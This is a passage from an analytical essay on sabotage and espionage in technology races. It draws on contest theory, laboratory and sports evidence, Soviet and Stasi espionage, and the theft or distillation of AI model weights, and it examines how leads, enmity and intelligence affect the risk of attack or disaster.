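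In 2003, the economist Kong-Pin Chen argued that people competing for a promotion have most reason to sabotage their strongest rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey describes several later models that agree. A contestant has to beat everybody to win, so damaging the weaker rivals achieves little if the strongest is likely to beat them anyway. Very able people may then refuse to compete because they expect to be the main target. The survey finds a parallel in satin bowerbirds, whose males wreck one another's courtship structures. When researchers added extra berries to some of these structures, other males destroyed those structures more.

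The argument depends on a single contestant winning. If everyone except the last contestant gets a prize, the weakest contestant becomes the best target for sabotage, because each of the others only needs somebody else to come last.

Even when there are only two contestants, and so no choice of target, the weaker one may sabotage more. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Deutscher and colleagues in which abler contestants gain more from effort, and effort and sabotage are substitutes. The weaker contestant therefore puts more into holding the other back. A state that cannot buy the best AI chips may be in this position, because spending more on its own programme would not speed it up much.

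If leading attracts attacks, a contestant may prefer not to lead too early. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) models three players who compete over two rounds. In the last round, the other two concentrate their sabotage on the leader if they can still catch up. Equal players foresee this, so none of them works or sabotages in the first round. If the players start out unequal, first-round sabotage may instead concentrate on an underdog.

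This result holds only if nobody can gain an unbeatable lead before the last round, since sabotaging a leader who has already won is pointless. A small lead is therefore more dangerous than either no lead or an unbeatable one. A state that expected sabotage might hold back, or it might try to go from no lead to an unbeatable one as fast as it could. The model doesn't capture this second response because it has two fixed rounds.

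Contestants who don't know who is ahead cannot single out the leader for sabotage. In 2013 Gürtler, Münster and Petra Nieken tested this in a laboratory with three-person contests. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, players who led going into the final round suffered more sabotage, and expecting this made people work less early on. When the experimenters kept the interim standings secret, people worked harder early on. States can try to hide their progress too, but a rival that sees nothing may assume they are far ahead.

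### Laboratory experiments

Much of the evidence comes from experiments, because saboteurs rarely keep records. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) put students into groups of four. One player set the prizes and the other three competed, with one prize for the winner and a smaller one for each loser. Each competitor chose a level of effort, e, which cost e²/70, and a level of sabotage, s, which cost s²/20 and reduced the output of both opponents. The computer then added a random number between −60 and +60 to each competitor's output. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and 336 students took part across all versions of the experiment.

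The reasoning for two equal rivals also gives a prediction for each gap between the winner's and losers' prizes. The table compares these predictions with how far effort and sabotage rose from their levels when all three prizes were equal.

| Gap between prizes | Predicted rise in effort | Observed rise in effort | Predicted rise in sabotage | Observed rise in sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
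| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the gap between prizes, but more slowly than the theory predicts. The published version, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), also reports that both rose with the gap. Introducing a gap raised sabotage by about as much as predicted, but quadrupling the gap did not quite double that increase. Players also committed some sabotage when all the prizes were equal, although they gained nothing by it. The theory thus seems to get the direction right, but its numerical predictions deserve little trust.

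Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 when the instructions called the activity "sabotage" and described the players as an employer and employees, instead of using neutral labels. It fell further, to 4.4, when all four players could exchange text messages. Effort also rose with messaging, from 34.3 to 43.6, partly because many groups settled on high, equal prizes.

But the messages stopped affecting effort and sabotage in the last round, when nobody had any future cooperation to protect. The same might happen in a race to a decisive technology if both sides knew the end was near. Talks between rivals may therefore do more good early in the race than near its end.

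In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students, in sessions of eight, spend half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and putting the letters in them. The students then counted one another's envelopes and rated their quality. To find out who had been honest, the researchers paid a postal worker to count and rate the envelopes as well.

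In one version, each student earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Another version added a $25 bonus for the best producer, as judged by a supervisor. In a third version, the pay and the bonus also depended on the students' counts and ratings of each other's envelopes, so a student could sabotage a rival by undercounting the rival's envelopes or rating them too low.

| Average per student | Pay per envelope | Added bonus | Added bonus, with sabotage possible |
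|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality, by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality, by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus made students work harder when sabotage was impossible, but when it was possible they produced less than they did with no bonus. Undercounting someone's envelopes does not reduce the number actually made, so Carpenter and colleagues examined whether students' expectations explained the drop. Only 60% of students in the sabotage version thought the others would report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. The drop in output disappeared once the analysis controlled for this expectation. But students answered the question after they had finished working, so some may have become more suspicious because they had done badly.

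Students also marked each other down by about one envelope in the version where their ratings had no effect on anyone's pay, nearly half the two-envelope gap in the sabotage version. Competition may produce some hostility that a payoff calculation leaves out. The published article, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), likewise concludes that such contests raise effort only when "office politics" is absent.

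### Evidence from sport

Sport is one of the few settings outside the laboratory where officials record something like sabotage. Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three in 1995, a case Chowdhury and Gürtler describe. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams then fielded more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. Carpenter and colleagues add that scoring showed no net change, as one would expect if the extra attack and obstruction cancelled out.

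Corral and colleagues compared the seasons before and after the same change. Teams that were ahead became more likely to have a player sent off, which suggests they fouled to protect their lead. Sendings-off were generally less likely when the goal difference was large.

British horse racing also suggests that close contests encourage sabotage. In handicap races, the better horses carry extra weight to even out the field. Brown and Chowdhury found that this made the top-ranked horse less likely to win, but that jockeys also interfered more with other horses by bumping or blocking them. By analogy, helping a laggard catch up in a technology race could increase sabotage, although it would also make the laggard less afraid of being shut out.

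Balafoutas and colleagues studied the 2007 and 2009 judo world championships. Between the two, a rule change let each competitor commit one offence without a penalty, and the number of offences rose. Lower-ranked competitors committed more of them, and higher-ranked competitors were more often the victims.

Fouls and extra defenders are only rough measures of sabotage, because a defender may foul by accident and fielding an extra defender is not itself sabotage. But the sports results agree fairly well with the theory's predictions that sabotage increases with the prize, decreases with the penalty and tends to hit the stronger side.

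### From contests to states

Most of the remedies in this literature need someone in charge of the contest. An employer can reduce the gap between prizes, keep contestants apart, hide the standings or dismiss a saboteur. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that a war has no organiser. In judo, letting a single offence go unpunished increased the number of offences, and between states every offence goes unpunished unless the victim or its allies respond.

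Retaliation can partly replace a referee. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite experiments in which the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage. But the victim has to know who did it, and the two sides have to meet again. Covert sabotage makes the culprit hard to identify, and the winner of a race to a decisive technology may no longer need to worry about the loser. Retaliation can also make the damage spiral, as sometimes happened in an experiment by Bolle and colleagues where players could retaliate against retaliation.

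An employer can also make losing less painful by paying the winner less and the losers more. But a decisive technology may be impossible to divide, and a promise to share its benefits is hard to make credible because the winner could break it after winning.

The models also assume that somebody always wins. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that a patent race may have no winner, and the same is true of a technology race. Two states that keep wrecking each other's facilities might both fail to finish, or a third might overtake them. Economists had also done little work on defence, although a state can spend part of its racing budget protecting its sites, which raises h for its rival.

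Employers dislike sabotage because it reduces the output they want, but outsiders may not want the output of an arms race at all. Chowdhury and Gürtler accept that where effort is itself wasteful, as in conflict, the prospect of sabotage may help by discouraging that effort. This might appeal to someone who wants both the United States and China to slow down on AI, but these models include only the resources each side spends and leave out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

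## Stealing the leader's work

Theft helps the laggard catch up without delaying the leader's programme, while sabotage narrows the gap by slowing the leader. Theft is also less likely to start a war, partly because the victim may not notice it in time. Oscar Seborer spied on the Manhattan Project, and the FBI found out only after he defected to the Soviet Union in 1951, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019).

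### How theft changes the race

Suppose the leader needs 12 months to finish and the laggard needs 20, so the lead is 8 months. The laggard steals work that would have taken it 6 months. It spends a month checking the material and fitting it into its own programme, so it saves 5 months and the lead shrinks to 3. If luck matters enough that an 8-month lead gives the leader an 84% chance of finishing first, a 3-month lead gives it about 65%. If winning is worth 95 more than losing, the theft is worth about 18.5 to the laggard. Sabotage that delayed the leader by 5 months would change the odds by the same amount.

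Theft saves less time if the stolen work takes longer to put to use, and it can save none. A state that steals a finished bomb design gains no time if it still needs four years to make the plutonium and could have designed its own bomb in two of those years. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) repeats a contrast that Allen and Chan drew in 2017. Thieves who take the design of a physical weapon may lack the materials or factories to build it, whereas the stolen code of a cyberweapon is the weapon itself.

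How the leader responds to a theft depends on whether it expects more. In the contest model described earlier, both sides work harder when the race is close. With the numbers used there and W − L at 95, a single theft raises the leader's effort from 0.58 to 0.89. But if the leader expects half of everything it learns from now on to leak, each unit of effort adds only half a unit to its lead, and its effort falls to 0.44.

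A laggard that continuously copies the leader's work has less reason to sabotage the leader. Suppose the leader will finish in month 12 and the laggard, working alone, would finish in month 20. If a source supplies all of the leader's work and the laggard needs 3 months to reproduce it, the laggard will finish in month 15. Delaying the leader by 5 months would also delay the stolen material, so the leader would finish in month 17 and the laggard in month 20, still 3 months behind. To finish first, the laggard would have to delay the leader by more than 8 months, the leader's entire original lead.

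This restraint may not last. If 3 months is long enough for the winner to shut the laggard out, the laggard does best to copy for as long as it can and attack just before the leader finishes. By then the laggard has nearly everything it needs, so delaying the leader by little more than 3 months would be enough.

### Soviet atomic espionage

In September 1941, a spy in London told Soviet intelligence that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary of the historian David Holloway's work (1995). The most valuable information came later from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team who went to work at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. Ted Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union that year, at 19. The essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that spies made up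 less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The most important item was the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives compress a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. The Soviet Union received it from two separate spies. Having two sources mattered because Soviet scientists feared that the FBI had planted false information, and they had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed.

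The design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, because the Western allies had cornered the world's supply. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium, but extracting enough enriched uranium for a simpler type of bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium doesn't work in the simpler type, so the Soviet Union needed the more complex design its spies had delivered. A policy of denying materials to a rival can therefore fail if information leaks.

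The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On that estimate, espionage saved them two to three years and shortened the American monopoly by a third or more. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions estimates that it saved about two years.

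The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, told reporters that the spies helped Soviet scientists far more than the scientists liked to admit, by steering them away from false leads.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, though it admits that his figure looks like an expert's guess. That seems right, but some of the time saved came from a published source. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Nobody can say exactly how much each source contributed. "Up to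 three years" is a fair summary, but the true figure could be almost anywhere in that range.

A couple of years can matter a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. The essay argues that without espionage the Korean War would more likely have come later or not at all. This is plausible but hard to test, because between 1948 and 1950 the Communists also won the Chinese civil war and American troops left South Korea.

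### Khan's centrifuges and unwritten knowledge

The essay calls A. Q. Khan the most significant nuclear spy outside the Manhattan Project. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge designs and helped found Pakistan's enrichment programme. Even with the designs, Pakistan had to buy or make the parts and learn to run the machines, and took roughly another decade to become capable of building a bomb.

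Khan could offer more than most stolen documents because he had worked with the technology himself. Much of what makes a programme succeed is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that are hard to write down. A state can acquire some of it by bringing the spy home, but it then has to trust the spy with its most secret work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that mistrust limited the usefulness of Seborer and George Koval, another Soviet spy, after they left the United States.

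Tacit knowledge can also reach a rival without spying. During the Cold War the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of espionage. He then built missile systems for China.

### What East Germany gained

The effect of atomic espionage is hard to measure because it is a single case that nobody can rerun without the spies. The effect of East German industrial espionage is easier to measure because a complete log of what the spies delivered survived. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used this log to estimate how much spying narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany.

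The log belonged to the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. It lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with its arrival date, the source's code name and keywords describing the content. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. They then compared how much information an industry had received with later changes in the gap in total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

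Industries that received more information might have caught up anyway, for instance if the Stasi concentrated on sectors the government already favoured. To address this, an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), controls for research in both countries and for the size of the initial gap. It also estimates the effect using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, and separately using cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both estimates are somewhat larger than the main one. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if East Germany kept it to itself.

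According to the published estimate, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. For example, a ratio of 40% would instead have been about 35%.

We can be less confident in the total than in the direction of the effect. The 2017 version estimated that, without espionage, an average gap of 189% would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger, which would lower the ratio by just 2 or 3%. Yet the estimated effect of a given increase in information barely changed between versions. A typical (one standard deviation) increase narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points in the 2017 version and by 7.3 in the final one, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022). The totals presumably differ because the two versions used different methods to estimate what would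 have happened without any spying.

Some industries gained much more than the average. In the 2017 version, the electronics gap in 1989 was 416%, and it would have been an estimated 562% without espionage. A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit. Sectors already close to the West German level gained most, which fits Holloway's remark that Soviet scientists could use what they received because they were already so advanced. Theft therefore seems to help a leader's close rivals, which already threaten it most, more than its distant ones.

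Espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from Stasi files that the programme ultimately failed because its secrecy harmed research, which needs openness. Glitz and Meyersson also find that espionage harmed research, but that its benefits outweighed the harm. Still, East Germany remained far behind after two decades of copying on this scale. A competitor that steals technology but neglects its own research may stay close to the leader without ever being able to overtake it.

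### Why model weights are worth stealing

Stolen model weights are closer to a finished product than a stolen bomb design or centrifuge drawing. The weights hold the results of the leader's data, computing power, and trial and error, including know-how that nobody wrote down, so a thief can skip the training and start using the model almost at once.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter less if AI improves mainly from enlarging existing kinds of systems, since there would be few simple ideas to steal. Stealing a model's weights would matter more in that case, however, because the more a model's quality depends on expensive training, the more a thief saves by copying the result.

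Stolen weights still have important limits. They lose value as soon as the leader trains a better model, and they don't give the thief the ability to make the next one. Using them also requires computing power, which Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, expects to be the main constraint on states that steal American models.

A laggard that steals the leader's best model but has one twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power can run only one copy for every 25 that the leader runs. If the copies do AI research, the leader will soon pull away again. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei and Nvidia suggest that China's disadvantage in new chips is about this large, although it also has Nvidia chips that it bought earlier.

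*Against racing to AGI* uses the threat of theft to question whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage through AI. Such an advantage may require being many steps ahead, and a rival that can steal each new model will never be many steps behind. This is a good argument against racing when progress is slow, but it is weaker if AI systems start to improve very quickly, because the leader might gain a decisive advantage between one theft and the next.

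### How well developers guard them

A RAND report from 2024, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of security for AI developers. A company at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. *Against racing to AGI*, written a year later, reports a general belief that AI companies were at level two or three, and considers it very unlikely that they could reach level four or five through a quick fix over a few months. Brundage cites the same RAND research as finding that leading companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers, though some expected to build extremely capable systems sooner.

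Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was protected against sophisticated non-state attackers, a much weaker claim than being safe from a rival government. Brundage also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies have an incentive to relax them, because a company that slows its research to guard its weights may fall behind another American company, while the whole country would bear the harm from a foreign theft.

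The known cases so far are modest. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 American authorities arrested a Chinese national in California on charges of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Neither case is known to have involved the weights of a leading model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful theft by a state might never become public.

The people who steal AI secrets may also have different motives from the atomic spies. Most of the Manhattan Project spies acted out of political conviction, and few people would have risked decades in prison or execution for money alone. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will matter more in private companies, where the penalties for spying are lower. It adds that nationalism, or a belief that software should be open to everyone, could also motivate an AI researcher.

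### Learning from a rival's outputs

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, which the developer can collect through ordinary paid access. This is cheap and requires no spying, but the copy is incomplete because the answers show what the model does but not how its makers built it.

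OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's researchers later denied training their R1 model on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages in their training data would have contained some AI-generated text. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether distillation was deliberate, because both deliberate distillation and ordinary web data can make a model's writing resemble a rival's.

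In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That is far less than the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. If the estimate is roughly right, stealing the weights of the newest American models could close the gap for a while.

But the gap between published models may be a poor guide to what China could do without American work to learn from. If Chinese developers have benefited from distillation, copying has already shortened the gap, and better protection would widen it. The estimate also covers only the quality of models, not how many copies each side can run.

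### Does a smaller lead make the race riskier?

Theft can also affect how carefully both sides behave, by narrowing the leader's advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes the best-known argument that a small lead is dangerous. As *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises it, the risk is greatest when the rivals strongly dislike losing to each other, when they know about each other's projects, and when the leader is only slightly ahead.

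In a simple version with two developers, each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its technology won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a developer down, so the one with the higher capability minus safety wins. The leader's advantage in capability is d. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a developer minds losing.

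If the leader chooses s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which would be worth about s − d to it. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e). The laggard prefers to accept defeat as long as s is no higher than d/e, so the leader can afford a safety level of

**s = d/e**

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses safety of 0.5. If theft halves its lead, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning is general. A leader with a big lead can spend some of it on safety, and a thief takes that option away.

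Stafford and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide in each period whether to use what they have or wait until they understand it better. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of a disaster that harms both sides. If it knows more than it needs for the version it uses, the risk is lower.

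A laggard that will lose if it waits can gamble by using its immature technology, with a 10% chance of disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1. The table leaves out later rounds and the leader's response, which the full model includes.

| Enmity (e) | Chance that the gamble wins | Value of gambling | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | −0.24 | −0.20 | Wait |
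| 0.6 | 20% | −0.52 | −0.60 | Gamble |
| 0.6 | 2% | −0.63 | −0.60 | Wait |

Only the laggard in the middle row is dangerous while it is behind, because it badly wants to avoid losing and has a real chance of winning if it is reckless. Its gamble carries a 10% risk of disaster in a round. If it caught up, it would know enough to use an equally powerful version with perhaps a 1% risk, so even if both sides used the technology, the combined risk would be about 2%. The laggards in the other two rows wait while they are behind, so catching up would increase the danger by giving them a reason to start taking risks.

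Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, and riskier when enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind. They prove this by assuming, among other things, that using well-understood technology carries little risk and that both sides would rather lose than suffer a disaster. In their model, more enmity never reduces the risk, whatever the size of the lead.

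That last result counts against theft even where a smaller lead would be safer, because victims who discover a theft resent it. The discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have reduced the chance of placing nuclear weapons under international control. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* judges that the extra enmity from AI espionage would probably outweigh any benefit from a closer race, but it has no measurement to support this. An undiscovered theft would add no enmity.

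A better reason to doubt that stealing weights would make a desperate laggard safer is that a thief gets the capability before it understands the technology. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, catching up reduces risk because the laggard gains that understanding along with the capability. Stolen weights retain whatever safe behaviour the leader trained into them, but the thief may remove that behaviour and lacks the leader's experience of how the model fails.

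Suppose stolen weights raise the laggard's chance of winning by gambling from 20% to 45% but leave the chance of disaster at 10%. In the first row of the table, gambling is now worth −0.19 to the laggard, slightly more than waiting, so even a rival with little enmity would gamble.

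## What each side knows about the other

The sabotage condition assumes the rival's chance of winning is known, but a real government has to estimate it, often from its spies' reports. Better information can prevent an attack or cause one.

### A worked case with imperfect intelligence

Suppose a state doesn't know whether its rival is close to finishing or far behind. If the rival is close, the state gains 14.25 on average from an attack and loses 12 by carrying it out, as in the earlier example of a laggard that expects to be shut out. If the rival is far behind, the state gains nothing and still loses 12. If x is the probability that the rival is close, attacking is worthwhile when 14.25x is greater than 12, so x has to be above about 84%.

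The state starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that its rival is close, so it waits. Its intelligence service, which is right 90% of the time whether the rival is close or far behind, then reports that the rival is close. In 100 such situations, the rival would be close in 40, and the service would correctly say so in 36 of them. The rival would be far behind in the other 60, and the service would wrongly call it close in 6. So 36 of the 42 reports that the rival is close would be correct. The state now thinks there is an 86% chance that its rival is close, and it attacks.

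For a starting belief π and accuracy a, the belief after an alarming report is

**x = πa / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − a))**

A report from an 80% accurate intelligence service would have raised x only to 73%, and the state would have waited. A report gives the state reason to attack only if the service is at least about 89% accurate.

| Belief beforehand that the rival is close | Report (90% accurate) | Belief afterwards | Choice |
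|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 40% | Wait |
| 40% | Close | 86% | Attack |
| 40% | Far behind | 7% | Wait |
| 90% | None | 90% | Attack |
| 90% | Close | 99% | Attack |
| 90% | Far behind | 50% | Wait |

The calm state in the top half of the table attacks only because it has an intelligence service, and in one out of seven attacks its rival is actually far behind. The frightened state in the bottom half would attack if it had no intelligence, but a reassuring report stops it. Whether spying makes an attack more likely therefore depends largely on what the state feared beforehand.

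Spies can also prompt an attack by finding targets, even if they provide no new evidence that the rival is close. If an agent's plan of the site raises the attack's chance of success from 50% to 80%, the gain from attacking a close rival rises to 22.8, and the state needs to be only 53% sure that the rival is close. The 80% accurate report is then enough to justify an attack.

A second report helps only if it comes from a separate source. Two independent reports, each 80% accurate, would raise x to 91%, but two reports that repeat one informant's claim are no better evidence than one. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mostly on a single Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

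### Preventive war on suspicion

A real rival chooses whether to build a weapon, and its choice depends on whether it expects anyone to notice. The worked case leaves this out by treating the rival's progress as a fact to discover. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that peace prevails if the decision to build is perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters states from building. If the decision is hidden, a state may be tempted to build secretly and present its enemies with a finished weapon. Its enemies know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

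In a simplified model, the stronger state would lose 40 if the weaker state finished a weapon, and 10 by launching an attack certain to prevent it. The weaker state would gain 30 from the weapon and lose 6 by running the programme. If the stronger state could see the programme, it would attack, so the weaker state would never start one.

If the stronger state cannot see whether the weaker one has a programme, no predictable choice is stable. The weaker state would build if it knew it would never be attacked, and the stronger state would have no reason to attack if it knew the weaker one never built. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random. The stronger state attacks 80% of the time, which leaves the weaker state with nothing to gain from building. The weaker state builds 25% of the time, which leaves the stronger state equally well off whether or not it attacks, so three quarters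 of the attacks hit a state that has no programme.

This gets worse when the attacker loses less by attacking. If the attacker loses only 4, the weaker state builds 10% of the time, and nine attacks in ten hit a state with no programme. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to target a state that is not arming.

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 Iraq war, rejecting the widely shared view that misperception and other irrational behaviour caused it. Washington had some reason for suspicion, because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspectors were out of the country from late 1998 until November 2002. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. On Debs and Monteiro's account, this finding does not prove that the decision to invade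 was irrational, since a state acting on reasonable suspicion will sometimes attack a country that has no such programme.

This explains why the United States could not be sure better than it explains why it attacked in March 2003. By then inspectors had been back for months, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Inspectors can never prove that nothing is hidden, but the uncertainty was shrinking, which was a reason to wait. American officials also expected a short and fairly cheap war. In the simple version above, a state that badly underestimates the cost of war will attack on much thinner evidence. So misperception probably did matter, though more about the cost of the war than about Iraq's weapons.

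### Refusing inspection

A country with no weapons programme could try to avoid an attack by letting inspectors in. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, add this option to a game between a nation that wants a bomb and an enemy with an imperfect intelligence system. They find that the enemy is more willing to attack when its intelligence is less accurate.

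The calm state in the table attacked only because its service was accurate. The effect is different here because the enemy starts with a different belief. If it thinks that 80% of nations that refuse inspection are building a bomb, a report of "no bomb" from a 70% accurate service still leaves a 63% chance of a bomb. The same report from a 95% accurate service leaves a 17% chance. Mapping Ignorance's *There may not be weapons of mass destruction. Should we still attack?* explains that an enemy with nearly perfect intelligence attacks only when it detects a bomb. With somewhat worse intelligence, it may sometimes attack whatever the report, so attacks can become far more frequent.

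In one tragic outcome, the nation builds nothing and the enemy's intelligence correctly finds nothing, but the nation still refuses inspection and the enemy attacks. A later version, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), considers why an unarmed nation would refuse. It may hope that doubt will deter an attack, or it may want to provoke one to win support at home and abroad.

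More accurate intelligence can benefit both the nation that gathers it and the nation suspected of building a bomb, but this may depend on the suspect knowing how accurate it is. Ma and Biran (2023), in *Attacking a nuclear facility*, find that when both sides know the accuracy, an improvement helps the weaker nation, which is the suspect, as well as the stronger one. If only the stronger nation knows the accuracy, the weaker nation does not necessarily gain. The suspect may also be able to interfere with the intelligence. In the model of Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023), in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, a would-be bomb builder does better if it can turn its enemy's intelligence into random noise.

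### Deliberate ambiguity

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström argue in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) that a small power that refuses inspection and keeps a big power guessing gets some of the protection that weapons would give it, so it has less reason to build them. Forcing it to admit inspectors could then backfire, because a state known to be defenceless has more reason to arm.

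Even a small chance that a state is armed can deter an attack. If a neighbour would gain 10 by invading an unarmed state and lose 50 by invading an armed one, a one-in-six chance of weapons is enough to keep it out. Saddam Hussein seems to have reasoned this way. He told his FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American response to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

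But both audiences hear the same rumours. In the simple game above, the stronger state attacks once it thinks a programme is more than 25% likely. The suspect therefore has to keep its neighbour's estimate above 17% and the stronger state's below 25%. It is hard to stay within such a narrow range using evasions and half-denials, and Saddam failed to do so.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

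A side may also exaggerate its progress to make its rival give up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States raced to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

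Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to illustrate a model in which the danger is an accident rather than an attack. The model builds on Armstrong and colleagues' safety race, in which each side can get ahead by cutting safety, but lets luck affect who wins. It compares states that know both sides' capabilities, states that know only their own, and states that know neither.

Learning a rival's capability leads states to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but to cut back sharply on safety if they turn out to be close.

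Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the main illustration from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of both capabilities is safer than secrecy as long as a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning. Above that, secrecy is safer. States that know neither side's capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile.

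The historical cases fit this pattern, though they don't test it. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik made it public that the race was close, and the United States rushed to prioritise its own delayed satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues matched a case to each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge. Most of these cases also concern how fast a state built, not how much safety it gave up.

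### Racing a project that had stalled

The Allies spent much of the Second World War racing a German bomb programme that was making little progress. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, so Allied scientists assumed that Germany had a head start. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The US Army took over the American project the same year and began to expand it greatly.

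In late 1943 the Americans set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for the German nuclear programme. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were still struggling to build a working reactor, and that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Some officers suspected that the papers had been planted. The mission removed the remaining doubt in April 1945, when it reached the unfinished reactor in the village of Haigerloch and captured most of the leading scientists.

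Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said he would have done nothing for it had he known the Germans would fail. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. Good intelligence might have prevented a race in 1942, but by late 1944 the project had its own momentum and a possible use against Japan, so learning that Germany was not competing changed little.

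### Why AI progress is hard to see

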